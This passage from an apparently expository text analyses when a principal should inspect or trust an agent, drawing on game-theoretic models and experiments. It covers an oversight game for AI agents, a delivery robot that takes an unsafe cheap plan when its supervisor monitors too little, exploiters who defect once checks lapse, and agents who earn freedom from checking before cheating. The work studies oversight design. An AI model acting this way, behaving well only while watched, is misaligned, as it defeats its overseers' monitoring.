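Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, avoid the problem by designing the payoffs so that the two sides' interests align. At each step, the AI agent either acts on its own or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can correct the agent only if it asks and she is overseeing. They prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent gains by acting on its own more often, the human is no worse off.

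One condition of the guarantee is that asking is a burden for the agent. Another is that the game has a potential, a single shared quantity that rises or falls by exactly as much as either player's payoff when that player changes strategy. Games with a potential always have an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The delivery game with an objecting supervisor has no such equilibrium, so it has no potential and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

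Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as specifications for a designer to meet. They trained two language models to play the agent and the human on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The models learned to ask and to oversee at risky moments, which reduced safety violations. This is encouraging for a designer who controls both sides' rewards, but a supervisor who has rented somebody else's robot usually lacks that control.

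### A robot that does not know its supervisor

A more serious problem with the 43% rate is that Zahedi and colleagues calculate the boundary with the payoffs for a supervisor who objects to the shared tray, as though the robot were certain of facing one. They assume elsewhere that the robot is unsure which supervisor it has, and in their example half of the possible supervisors would accept the tray.

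Let r be the chance, in the robot's estimation, that its supervisor would accept the cheap plan. An accepting supervisor who reads the plan lets it through, so reading deters the robot only to the extent that it expects an objection. The condition for the safe plan becomes

(1 − r)(10 − 10qN + 3qE) > 4.26

When r is 0, this is the original boundary. When r is 0.5, an objecting supervisor has to read about 85% of plans, which costs her 0.81, or watch about 66% of deliveries, which costs her 5.2. The saving from reading plans at random instead of reading all of them shrinks from 0.55 to 0.14.

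Following the original advice would be expensive in this case. If she reads 43% of plans and the robot thinks it has an even chance of an accepting supervisor, the cheap plan costs the robot about 15.7 on average. The safe plan costs it 17.80, so it takes the cheap plan every time. She catches the robot on fewer than half of the deliveries, and her average cost is about 12.3.

If r is above 0.574, the supervisor can't deter the robot even by reading every plan, because the robot does better by proposing the shared tray each time and accepting the occasional refusal. There is then a stable pair of fixed choices, in which the robot always proposes the shared tray and a supervisor who objects always reads the plan and sends it back. She never gets an unsafe delivery, but she loses 1.835 every time.

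The obvious remedy is for the supervisor to tell the robot that she objects to shared trays. If it believes her, r falls to 0 and the required rate returns to 43%. It has good reason to believe her, because she would gain nothing from pretending to object. Zahedi and colleagues doubt that communicating constraints would work in their setting, since the robot would have to identify conflicts between them and explain itself to the supervisor. That may be true of a long list of rules, but telling the robot about this one objection would halve the reading she has to do.

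### Thirty-two students and a robot

Zahedi and colleagues tested whether people find a good rate by themselves. They asked 32 engineering graduate students to imagine supervising the robot for an hour. The students could spend any part of the hour monitoring it and the rest grading exam papers for pay. The researchers merged reading and watching into a single option, "monitor the robot", to keep the task simple.

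The students saw their payoffs and learned that the robot might take the cheap plan if they monitored too little. In each of five trials, every student chose how to split the hour and then saw the result. The robot didn't adapt to their choices in earlier trials.

The best answer was to monitor 0.327 of the time, or 19.62 minutes. That rate applies to a supervisor who only watches, so merging the two options left the students with the more demanding one. The exact boundary is 0.3277, and under the model's payoffs a robot monitored at a rate of 0.327 would still slightly prefer the cheap plan.

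In the first trial, 5 students chose a monitoring time close to the optimum. Another 18 monitored for longer than they needed to and lost grading pay. The other 9 monitored too little, and the robot took the cheap plan and failed to make the delivery.

The students made fewer extreme choices as the trials went on. By the last two, few monitored for less than a quarter of the hour or more than three quarters. *Game-theoretic Model of Trust to Infer Human's Observation Strategy of Robot Behavior* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2021), a workshop paper on the same data, describes these later choices as clustering around the optimum. The longer paper, however, reports that the choices in the final trial still differed significantly from the optimum. Zahedi (2023), in *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction*, estimated that after the fourth trial about 45% of students had never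 come within 0.05 of it.

Fifteen students earned well on average but kept adjusting their time, and sometimes cut it too far and took a large loss. Of the 30 who explained how they had chosen, 12 had recognised an optimisation problem, and most of the others had used trial and error. When asked about software that suggested the best strategy, 24 of 31 said they would use it.

### Does a recommendation help?

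The researchers then tested such a recommendation on 26 students. Each student watched the robot step by step over seven rounds and could leave at any time to label images for points. The safe plan took 29 steps and the shorter one 22. Half of the students were told they needed to watch at least 10 steps to ensure safe behaviour, but could ignore this advice. The other half got no recommendation.

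Students with the recommendation stayed closer to 10 steps, and the difference between the groups over all the rounds was statistically significant. In the final round, the group without advice still differed significantly from the optimum, but the advised group did not. With only 13 people in a group, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Zahedi therefore added an equivalence test, which showed that the advised group's average was within 2.5 steps of the recommendation.

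That margin is generous when the penalty starts at a fixed point, because a student who watched 8 steps would count as close to the optimum but would trigger the unsafe plan. Watching too few steps lost 200 points, while each extra step lost only about 7. A student who didn't know where the threshold was had good reason to stay well above it, so a difference from the optimum isn't necessarily a mistake.

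This is decent evidence that people will follow a recommended rate. The experiment doesn't test whether the rate is right, because the experimenters programmed the robot to behave safely if a student watched enough. A real robot might respond to different incentives, or fail to work out its best response.

Neither study used random checks. In the model, a rate of 33% means that the supervisor watches about one delivery in three, and the robot can't tell which. The students watched part of every delivery or every hour. A robot that knew its supervisor always left after ten steps would only need to behave well for those ten steps. This can't happen in the model, because the robot can't change plans, but the shared tray still has to come into view before the supervisor leaves, and watching for a fixed share of the time can't guarantee that.

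### How much trust the strategy needs

Sengupta and colleagues say in the workshop paper that their strategy "does not need the human to place their trust on the robot". They are right that the supervisor needn't believe the robot is well disposed towards her, because the strategy works even though the robot would take the easier plan if it could.

But Zahedi and colleagues also define trust as choosing not to observe the robot, and by that definition a supervisor who reads 43% of plans trusts it on the other 57% of deliveries. She relies on the robot for those deliveries because she expects it to respond to her checks. To do so, the robot has to know how often she checks, compare its expected costs correctly and show her the plan it will actually follow. They acknowledge that applying the strategy to agents other than robots would mean allowing for irrationality and limited ability to calculate.

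She also has to trust the numbers. Zahedi and colleagues set the robot's penalty for a failed delivery at 20, twice the cost of carrying out the cheap plan. If the penalty were 15, she would have to read 85% of plans instead of 43%, and if it were 14.26 or less, reading couldn't deter the robot. For large tasks, finding both plans may take too long, so Zahedi and colleagues suggest estimating the costs from a simplified version of the problem and accept that the resulting strategy may be worse.

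Reading too few plans is much worse than reading too many, because the robot switches completely to the cheap plan at the boundary. Reading 43% of plans saves her 0.55 per delivery compared with reading all of them, but if that rate is too low, her cost jumps from 0.40 to about 12.3. If she thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that 43% is too low, and is sure that reading every plan would be enough, she should read every plan. Reading 60% would cost her 0.57, less than reading them all, and would still deter a robot whose gain from the cheap plan was 40% larger than she thought.

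## When checking makes compliance less likely

In the models so far, a check has either left the contractor's behaviour unchanged or made him more careful, but it could also make him less careful. A contractor who takes pride in his work may resent an owner who sends an inspector, and put less effort into the job than if she had relied on him.

Suppose he complies with probability 0.94. Inspecting the job is then worth 9.4 − 2 = 7.4 to the owner and trusting him is worth 9.4 − 2.4 = 7.0, so she should inspect. But if the prospect of an inspection lowers that probability to 0.89, inspecting is worth 8.9 − 2 = 6.9, which is less than 7.0, so she should trust him.

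Let h be the drop in the probability of compliance that a check causes. With a perfect inspector, checking beats trusting when

(1 − p)L > c + hG

At p = 0.94, checking is worthwhile for the owner only if it lowers the probability of compliance by less than 0.04. At p = 0.9, the limit is 0.2, because a perfect inspection protects her from the loss of 40, and each extra deviation costs her only the gain of 10. Resentment therefore matters most with contractors she would almost trust without checking.

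A poor inspector changes this, because he misses some of the extra bad work. If he catches 54% of faults and raises no false alarms, each extra deviation gives her an expected loss of 10 + 0.46 × 40 = 28.4. At p = 0.9, a drop in p of about half a percentage point is enough to make his inspection worse than trusting.

### A minimum the principal can impose

The best-known evidence for such a drop comes from an experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). An agent had 120 points and decided how many to give a principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the session. A selfish agent would give the minimum if there was one and nothing otherwise, so a principal who expected selfishness should always have imposed one.

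Agents said what they would give in each case before learning the principal's choice. The principal's earnings below are twice the average transfer.

| Minimum available | Average transfer if imposed | Average transfer if not imposed | Principal's earnings if imposed | Principal's earnings if not imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 | 24.4 | 50.2 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 | 35.0 | 46.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 50.8 | 53.4 |

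Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. A minimum of 20 did little harm overall, because it forced selfish agents to give 20 points they would otherwise have kept. That made up for most of what other agents held back. A minimum of 5 made selfish agents give only slightly more, and generous agents still gave less. Roughly a quarter of principals imposed the minimum when it was 5 or 10, and about half did when it was 20.

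Principals who imposed a minimum expected to receive less than those who didn't, and agents correctly guessed this. When Falk and Kosfeld asked agents how they felt about the minimum, most of those who had reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

Falk and Kosfeld's minimum isn't a check, because the principal learns nothing from it and can't use it to punish anyone. It is more like an owner buying the cable herself so that the contractor can't use anything thinner. The agents also hadn't promised anything, so unlike a contractor who has agreed to a plan, they could give less without breaking their word. The contractor may find it easier to stop doing extras, such as pointing out a mistake in the owner's drawing, than to use bad cable. The experiment is therefore better evidence that control reduces generosity than that it reduces compliance.

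### What the replications found

Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) repeated the sessions with a minimum of 10 and called the result "an unsuccessful replication study". In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) ran four replications of the sessions with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 people from different student populations. They largely confirmed that some agents give less when controlled, but the reductions were usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of the minimum. The entry *The Hidden Costs of Control* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists this outcome as mixed.

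The share of people who react badly to being checked may differ from place to place. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) call this reaction control aversion. They compared older and younger people from East and West Germany to separate the influence of a political system from differences between generations.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their participants Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire, which describes imaginary workplaces and asks how motivated the reader would be in each. They answered much as Falk and Kosfeld's participants had, but behaved differently in the game. To find out why, the researchers ran the game with 228 more people, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. In this version, the harm from control significantly outweighed its benefit.

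People seem to object to control more strongly when acting on their objections is free. This is a good reason to discount surveys in which employees say that monitoring would make them work less. It also suggests that the original result is at the high end of a range. The minimum of 5 halved the average transfer, but an owner with 40 at stake shouldn't assume that an inspection will halve a contractor's goodwill.

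### Call centres and a climbing task

Evidence from real jobs supports the ordinary view that checks deter at least some workers. In an experiment reported in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied the monitoring at telephone fundraising centres, where employees could gain by recording false pledges. A significant fraction of employees behaved as "rational cheaters", who shirk when they expect to gain by it.

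Other employees didn't respond to the changes. *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort* (Dickinson and Villeval, 2004) describes them as employees who thought the employer was fair. Checking these workers may have wasted money, but their unchanged behaviour isn't a sign of resentment. The study is therefore evidence against assuming that everyone cheats when they can, but it offers little support for the idea that checks cause cheating.

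Dickinson and Villeval looked for both effects in one experiment, with 182 students in Lyon. In each round, a principal chose the probability of an audit, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The agent then had a minute to climb a hidden curve on a screen by clicking a mouse. The target was a height of 75, and clicking fast enough to reach it cost 20 points on average. An agent earned 100 points, but lost 40 if audited at a height between 40 and 74, and 80 if audited at a height below 40.

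An agent could reach 40 without paying for fast clicks, so a selfish agent should reach the target only if the audit probability was at least 20/40, or one half. With no risk of an audit, he should do nothing. But about a quarter of agents reached the target when there was no chance of an audit, and almost a third did when the chance was between 0.1 and 0.3. Dickinson and Villeval mention a US survey in which 83% of workers said they would be very likely to work hard if their employer couldn't check. The laboratory figure is much lower, but the agents had a dull task and were paired with a stranger, which is a hard test of work ethic.

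The researchers also varied how well the principal and agent knew each other and how the principal was paid. In half of the rounds, the computer matched principals and agents anonymously and changed the pairs each time. In the other half, the two people first spent five minutes asking each other about their hobbies, holidays and favourite bands, then stayed together for ten rounds. They sat side by side and knew they could discuss each other's decisions afterwards. In some sessions the principal earned more when the agent climbed higher, while in others she received a flat fee.

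| | Effect on height of raising the audit probability by 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Anonymous pair, principal gains from effort | +1.1 |
| Acquainted pair, principal gains from effort | about 0 |
| Anonymous pair, principal on a flat fee | +1.2 |
| Acquainted pair, principal on a flat fee | +1.6 |

Audits raised effort in three of the four conditions. The two flat-fee conditions did not differ to a statistically significant degree, so knowing the principal made no clear difference there. When the principal gained from the work and the pair had met, audits had no effect on average. Dickinson and Villeval describe this as monitoring crowding out the agent's own motivation, though in their estimates the crowding out cancels the deterrent effect of audits but does not reverse it.

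By the same estimates, acquainted agents climbed about 4.3 points higher than anonymous ones when there were no audits and the principal gained from the work. That advantage disappeared once the audit probability reached about 0.4. The published version, *Does monitoring decrease work effort* (2008), also reports that effort falls above a certain level of monitoring. In the 2004 data, acquainted agents climbed less than anonymous ones when the audit probability was above one half, but the difference could be due to chance.

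Reverse causation could also explain part of the pattern. Principals audited more after a poor performance, so a lazy agent in a lasting pair would be audited more, and the audits would seem to have made him lazy. However, reverse causation is unlikely to explain the whole result, because principals on a flat fee also reacted to poor performance, and in their pairs more auditing still went with more effort.

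Principals in acquainted pairs earned 92.6 points on average when they didn't audit and 68.0 when they set the audit probability above one half. The audit fee, rather than any benefit of trust, could explain nearly all of this gap, because it was 24 points at a probability of 0.6 and more at higher probabilities. Principals also went without audits in only 53 of 1,820 rounds, so the higher average is based on very few cases.

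It is less clear why they so rarely skipped the audit, since an audit probability of 0.1 or 0.2 was free but 0.3 and above was not. Dickinson and Villeval point to a bias Heath described in 1999, in which people think others care more about pay and less about the work than they do themselves. Participants in the $5 trust experiments made a similar mistake when they underestimated how many strangers would return the money.

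### Monitoring by computer

Many employers now check on their staff with software that records calls, keystrokes or screens. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found no improvement in performance when such monitoring had no explicit purpose. Workers had better attitudes when the monitoring was open and less invasive.

A press summary of the published version, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023), is more pessimistic. According to Information for Practice's *Workplace surveillance is here, counting your mouse clicks and bathroom breaks*, performance declines as monitoring becomes more intense. If that pattern comes partly from ordinary workplaces, some of it may be because employers watch struggling teams more closely. We would also expect an average near zero if monitoring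 deters some workers and annoys others, as it did in Lyon.

The owner can't learn much from this about a single inspection before the walls close. Software that counts mouse clicks measures activity, which a worker can fake, while the inspector looks at the wiring itself and has an obvious reason to visit.

### Distrust, motivation and retaliation

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a check might backfire, and they lead to different advice.

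A check may reveal to the contractor that the owner expects him to cheat. He may then feel insulted, or decide that he has no good opinion left to live up to. On this account, the harm comes from the owner's choice to check, so an inspection she couldn't avoid wouldn't cause it.

A check may also change how the work feels. Psychologists argue that rewards and penalties that people experience as controlling can weaken intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. A contractor who used to wire houses well out of pride might start doing just enough to pass inspection. This could happen no matter who ordered the inspection or who gained from it.

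Alternatively, the contractor may do worse work to punish the owner for an inspection he regards as unkind, even if this also leaves him worse off. Economists call this negative reciprocity. It gives him a reason to do worse work only if that work hurts the person who checked.

Falk and Kosfeld ran further sessions in which the experimenters, rather than the principal, set the minimum. Agents gave more than when the principal had imposed the same minimum. They lost the same freedom of choice in both cases, so the difference suggests that they were responding to the principal's decision and not just to that loss. This fits both distrust and reciprocity as explanations.

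The flat-fee sessions in Lyon help to separate those two explanations. Agents there couldn't lower the principal's earnings by climbing less. Acquainted agents showed no sign of crowding out, which favours reciprocity. But a principal on a flat fee also had no selfish reason to audit, so agents may have taken no offence because they thought she was enforcing a fair standard. Dickinson and Villeval lean towards that reading.

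Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' flat-fee sessions suggest the opposite, because control did the most harm there even though nobody could lower the principal's pay. Giving less cost the agents nothing either, so some of them may have done it in protest. No single mechanism explains all of these results, and more than one may be involved.

All three explanations assume an agent who cares what others think of him, enjoys the work or holds grudges. The participants in these experiments were people. The payoffs of the delivery robot in the previous section include none of these motives, so in that model a check can only deter it or leave its choice unchanged.

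### Who orders the check

If the contractor objects to the owner's decision to check, she may be able to avoid the problem by not making that decision herself. If the building code requires an inspection of every house before the walls close, he can't infer her opinion of him from the inspection and has no reason to punish her for it. A company rule that applies to every contractor should work similarly, although someone at the company chose the rule.

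The field evidence for this is suggestive at best. Dickinson and Villeval describe studies by Barkema and Frey in which managers worked fewer hours when a chief executive monitored them closely, but more when a parent company monitored them impersonally. They consider the data inconclusive because hours are a crude measure of effort and other differences between the firms could explain the result.

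If the code makes a check compulsory, the owner avoids giving offence but loses the chance to earn goodwill by showing trust. In a 2002 experiment by Fehr and List, which Dickinson and Villeval summarise, agents were less trustworthy when threatened with punishment, and more trustworthy when the principal could have threatened them but chose not to. An owner can show trust by skipping an inspection only if she was free to order one.

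Resentment also affects how often an owner who announces random checks should make them. A low rate may annoy contractors less, but it also takes less resentment to make one cheat. If she checks 21% of her houses, a contractor loses only 0.15 on average by using thin cable, so he will use it if getting back at her is worth more than 0.15 to him. If she checks 30%, he loses 1.5, so getting back at her would have to be worth ten times as much. The owner is therefore safer checking 30%, despite the slightly higher fees, unless the higher rate makes him that much more resentful.

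## Checking less as a record of compliance grows

When an owner builds many houses with the same contractor, each inspection he passes gives her a reason to expect sound wiring in the next house, so it seems sensible to check often at first and less often later. How quickly she should cut back, and whether she should ever stop checking, depends on why he has complied so far.

### A contractor whose reliability never changes

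Suppose the contractor botches a fixed share of his jobs, whether or not anyone is watching, and the owner has no idea what that share is. She treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n inspections without a fault, her chance of a fault in the next house should be

1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives one half before the first inspection, one third after one clean inspection and one twelfth after ten. If she looks only one house ahead, she checks while L/(n + 2) is larger than c, so she stops once n exceeds

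L/c − 2

In the example, n is 18. By then she has spent 36 on inspections, nearly as much as she would lose from one unnoticed deviation. The same is true for any L and c, because her total spending on inspections, nc, equals L − 2c.

A single fault raises the number of inspections she needs from 18 to 38, because after k faults in n inspections the rule gives (k + 1)/(n + 2).

Her starting assumption matters just as much. Suppose she begins by expecting faults in 10% of houses. If that is a rough guess, equivalent to having seen about one fault in ten jobs, she can stop after 10 clean inspections. If it rests on ten faults in a hundred jobs, she needs 100 clean inspections, because a short clean run is weak evidence against a well-supported estimate.

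An owner who plans ahead checks for at least as long as one who considers only the next house, because an inspection can also improve her decisions about later houses. Suppose she has seen 30 clean inspections and has 100 houses left to build. The chance of a fault in the next one is 1/32, so an inspection saves her 1.25 on average and costs 2, a loss of 0.75 on that house alone. But if it revealed a fault, her estimate would rise to 2/33, and inspecting the other 99 houses would then save her about 42 in total. A 1/32 chance of saving 42 is worth 1.3, which is more than the 0.75 loss, so she should inspect. This extra value can't be negative, since she is free to ignore what she learns, and it disappears at the last house.

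The calculation assumes that she never learns whether the wiring is good in the houses she doesn't inspect. If bad wiring soon trips the breakers, the unchecked houses add to the record too, and she has much less reason to keep inspecting as a guide to later houses.

### Losses too large for any record

Now suppose the contractor wires hospitals, and an unnoticed fault would cost a million times as much as an inspection. Starting from the same assumption, the owner needs 999,998 clean inspections before she can stop checking. At one job a day, that would take more than 2,700 years, and the inspections would together cost about as much as one unnoticed fault.

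With a more generous assumption, she needs far fewer inspections. Suppose she gives the contractor an even chance of never deviating, and otherwise treats every rate of deviation as equally likely. After n clean inspections, the chance of a deviation on the next job is 1/(n + 2)², and she can stop after 998. A software agent might finish that many jobs in a week. But a contractor who deviates once in 10,000 jobs, a hundred times too often for her purposes, has a 90% chance of producing the same record. Her decision to stop would rest mostly on the even chance she gave him at the start, which 998 inspections hardly test.

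The owner may reasonably feel that she has no grounds for picking one starting assumption. Decision theorists have proposed rules for people who can't settle on a single probability. Under one of them, maximin expected utility, the chooser works out the lowest expected utility each act could have within a range of probabilities and picks the act whose lowest value is highest. If the chance of deviation could be anything from 0 to u, then u is the worst case both for trusting and for checking, so she checks when uL > c.

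She still has to choose u. A common choice is the highest rate of deviation that would give at least a 5% chance of a record this clean. In the house example, she then needs 59 clean inspections instead of 18, or 90 if the cutoff is 1%.

Another rule, minimax regret, compares each act with the one that would have been best in hindsight and picks the act whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Her shortfall is c if she checks needlessly and up to uL − c if she skips a check she needed, so she checks when uL > 2c. With the 5% cutoff, she stops checking after 29 clean inspections.

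For the hospital, maximin requires about 3 million clean inspections and minimax regret about 1.5 million, so under all the rules she has to check every job. The rules disagree about the house, but the difference hardly matters there. Maximin can also be too cautious to be useful. If her range includes every conceivable starting assumption, no record will narrow it, and she has to inspect ordinary houses forever.

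Checking every job may not be enough either. The rule of succession gives a 1/1,002 chance of a fault after 1,000 clean inspections. If the loss is 2 million and the inspector misses one fault in ten, her expected loss is about 200 per job, while she gains only 10. She should refuse the work unless he misses fewer than about one fault in 250. Reducing the loss will often be easier, for example with a cut-off switch that stops a fault from starting a fire. If that brought L back down to 40, she would again need only 18 clean inspections.

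### Records that go out of date

Contractors also change. They hire new staff, or get careless once a client stops looking. Achim and Knoepfle (2025), in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, model an agent whose quality can change at random moments. At each of these moments, the probability that the quality will be good equals the agent's effort at the time, and the quality then stays fixed until the next one. The principal, such as a government giving foreign aid, continuously decides whether to keep paying, and learns the agent's quality only by inspecting.

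A clean inspection makes her certain for the moment, so she has no reason to look again immediately. If the agent then makes no effort, her confidence falls over time. In the house example, suppose each job brings a 1% chance that the contractor's good habits lapse. The chance of sound wiring falls below 0.95 at the sixth house after a clean inspection, so she should inspect that one. She can never stop inspecting for good, because an inspection from fifty houses ago is almost no evidence about the current house.

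Achim and Knoepfle's agent chooses his effort with this in mind. When trust is high, he makes no effort and the principal doesn't inspect. Trust declines until she begins to inspect at random, at a constant rate. When trust is low, the relationship can either break down permanently or recover through a period of full effort that ends with an inspection at a predictable time. Achim and Knoepfle note that the US workplace safety agency leaves at least two years between inspections of the same site, which fits the period without inspections in their model.

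Making inspections easier can make matters worse here, because the principal may then inspect too often. This makes the relationship less valuable to the agent and weakens his reason to put in effort. She would do better if she could commit to inspecting at a fixed rate, even when she already knew what she would find, much like the owner who announces her random checks.

### Checking at random after a good start

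*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) tests a simple rule for checking less often by pitting it against an opponent designed to exploit it. Two players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma in which they get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other gets −1. Finding out what the other player did lowers a player's payoff by c, which is 0.25 unless stated otherwise.

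The traditional strategy for this game is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, so it requires a check in every round. Han and colleagues add a "trust-based" cooperator, who plays tit-for-tat until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the defections by k (here 3). After that, the truster always cooperates and checks each round with probability q (here 0.25). If a check reveals a defection, the truster returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

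The exploiter cooperates until the same threshold and then defects in every round. Han and colleagues assume that he knows exactly where the threshold is, which they describe as the worst case for the truster.

Their paper writes θ for k, p for q and ε for c. With R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, S for being exploited, P for mutual defection, and r rounds in all, a truster who meets an exploiter can expect a total of

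k(R − c) + E × S + (r − k − E)(P − c)

where E = [1 − (1 − q)^(r − k)]/q

E is the average number of rounds in which the exploiter takes advantage of the other player without being caught. The exploiter's total has the same form, with 2 in place of S and no deduction for checking after the threshold.

Over 50 rounds E is almost exactly 4. The truster ends up with −12.5 and the exploiter with 10.25. Two trusters playing together get about 46.3 each, while two tit-for-tat players get 37.5 each, because a check is deducted from their payoffs in every round. The exploiter gains 8 from the four rounds before he is found out, but loses far more by ending the cooperation. The formula is slightly odd in that it deducts nothing for the check that exposes him, but deducts a check from the truster's payoff in every later round, when there is little left to find out.

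Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy others with higher payoffs, to see which strategies last. Players can be trusters, exploiters or tit-for-tat players, or they can always cooperate or always defect. When checks are free, trusters and tit-for-tat players are both common. As c rises, tit-for-tat quickly disappears, and trusters are the most common type until c reaches about 0.3. When checks are very expensive, most players always defect, but cooperation is still more common than it would be without the trust-based strategies.

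How well trusters do also depends on the length of the relationship and the size of the stakes. With an average of 20 rounds, they do best when the stakes are moderate. If the payoffs are a tenth as large, checking uses up too much of them and defectors take over. If the payoffs are a thousand times as large, exploiters take over, because too few rounds remain to make up for one betrayal. In longer relationships, trusters stay common even when the stakes are high.

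The best checking rate lies between the extremes, because trusters who check too often waste money and those who rarely check lose to exploiters. When checks are cheap, careless trusters can reduce cooperation in the whole population, because they let exploiters multiply where tit-for-tat players would have stopped them.

Perret and colleagues extend the model to games with a weaker temptation to defect and to players who sometimes make mistakes. With c at 0.25 and 50 rounds, the trust-based strategies raise cooperation most when the temptation is strong. They make little difference in stag hunts, where each player does best by cooperating as long as the other does too. Once cooperation is established in a stag hunt, players who never check do well.

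Once players make errors, the trust-based strategies raise cooperation in stag hunts too. When a tit-for-tat player defects by accident, another tit-for-tat player retaliates, and one mistake can disrupt cooperation for many rounds. A truster who isn't checking that round doesn't notice the mistake and keeps cooperating. Where the temptation to defect is strong, the trust-based strategies help most when players err in about 2% or 3% of their moves. Checking only one round in 25 instead of one in four increases cooperation further in the games with less conflict, but reduces it in the prisoner's dilemma.

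The simulations fix k and q in advance, and a partner who loses a truster's trust can never regain it. The players also can't punish a defector except by defecting themselves, whereas the owner has another way to punish the contractor. One check in four is more than enough to deter a contractor who weighs his payoffs, so he has no reason to cheat even on the first house. She would inspect early on mainly to find out whether he is competent.

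### Good behaviour until near the end

Reputation gives an agent another reason to comply early on. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, study a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. It could start a price war against anyone who enters, but that would hurt the store too. If everyone knows this, the store won't fight in the last town, because there are no later competitors to deter. It therefore gains nothing by fighting in the second-last town, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

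Kreps and Wilson show that a little uncertainty stops this unravelling. If there is a small chance that the store likes to fight, even a store that doesn't will fight early on so that competitors keep thinking it might. In their example, a competitor gains half a unit by entering unopposed and loses half a unit in a price war. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the store likes to fight is then enough to keep competitors out as long as more than ten towns remain.

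The same reasoning applies to the contractor. Suppose there is no inspector, but the owner finds out after each house whether the wiring was sound, and the contractor wants her to keep hiring him. As in Sato's model, he is either honest or greedy. A greedy contractor cheats on the last house, so she should hire him for it only if she thinks the chance that he is honest is at least 0.8.

With two houses left, a 0.64 chance that the contractor is honest is enough for her to hire him. A greedy contractor now has a reason to comply at least some of the time, because that could get him the last job. If the overall chance of compliance is 0.8, she is willing to hire him, and a sound house then raises her estimate of the chance that he is honest from 0.64 to 0.64/0.8 = 0.8, which is what she needs to hire him for the last house. With n houses left, the required chance of honesty is 0.8ⁿ.

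| Houses left | Chance of honesty the owner needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.01 |

If she plans 30 houses and thinks there is a 10% chance that the contractor is honest, a greedy contractor will comply on the first 19 and then begin to cheat some of the time. After 19 sound houses, her chance that he is honest should still be 10%, because a greedy contractor would have produced the same record. The rule of succession would put the chance of a fault in the next house at 1/21 and lower it with each further sound house, although the actual risk starts to rise at that point.

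If nine contractors in ten are honest, as in an earlier example, a greedy contractor complies until the last house and cheats on that one. An owner who can inspect only once should save the inspection for the last house, although she should inspect at the beginning if she is learning about a fixed level of skill. She could also avoid telling the contractor which house is the last. Han and colleagues model this uncertainty by assuming there is always some chance of another round. The effect also depends on patience. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a store that cares too little about the future gives in to the first competitor.

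Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had people play an eight-round lending game in which most borrowers earned more by not repaying. After many repetitions, borrowers behaved roughly as the theory predicts, repaying early and defaulting more often towards the end, but they kept repaying for longer than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this if lenders believed that 17% of borrowers preferred to repay, on top of the share the experimenters had created. Later experimenters got similar results with the same payoffs, but when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour moved in a direction the theory doesn't predict. The pattern of early compliance and late cheating is therefore better established than the formula for when the cheating starts.

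### When people have to pay to look

In the lending game, lenders learned for free whether the borrower had repaid. Goeschl and Jarke (2014) ran a 12-round trust game with 152 students in Heidelberg, described in *Trust, but verify?*, in which some had to pay for this information. In each round, the first player could take a safe option, which gave both players 15 tokens, or trust the second. The second player could then share, which gave the first player 30 tokens and the second 25, or keep 50 and leave the first with 5. In one version, the first player saw the result automatically. In the others, they had to ask for it, either for free or for 5 tokens. The second player never learned whether the first had looked.

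| | Result shown automatically | Free check | Check costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rounds in which the first player trusted** | 64% | 69% | 71% |
| **Trusting rounds in which the first player saw the result** | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| **Joint earnings per round, after fees** | 46.0 | 47.3 | 46.0 |
| **First player's share in the last six rounds** | 44.7% | 44.8% | 39.0% |

Goeschl and Jarke expected less trust when checks cost money, but found no significant difference. Participants paid to check mostly in the early rounds and made only occasional spot checks later. This is close to the truster's strategy in Han and colleagues' model, although nobody had suggested it to the participants.

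Checking less cost first players money. Second players correctly expected fewer checks as the game went on, and a significant number of them started cheating in the second half. In the second-to-last round, first players who had to pay for checks got only 27% of the joint earnings. They don't seem to have expected this, since their confidence in their partners was about the same in all three versions. Goeschl and Jarke suspect that some second players were building what they call a second-order reputation, which earned them freedom from checks as well as trust. This is worth more than trust alone, because a player who isn't watched can cheat several times, whereas one who is can usually cheat only once.

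Checking could have declined even if trust hadn't grown, because a check in this game came after the partner had acted and could only guide later rounds. In the last round, even a very suspicious player had no reason to pay for one. But players cut back only if their early checks had shown good behaviour, and those who trusted without looking were more confident in their partners. Both facts suggest that the record influenced them.

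Goeschl and Jarke's published version of *Trust, but verify?* (2017) adds a condition in which first players could never see what their partners had done. Pairs still achieved almost half of the possible gains, so some of the trust in all of these conditions must come from what people believed about strangers before the game began.

### A robot that plans around its supervisor's trust

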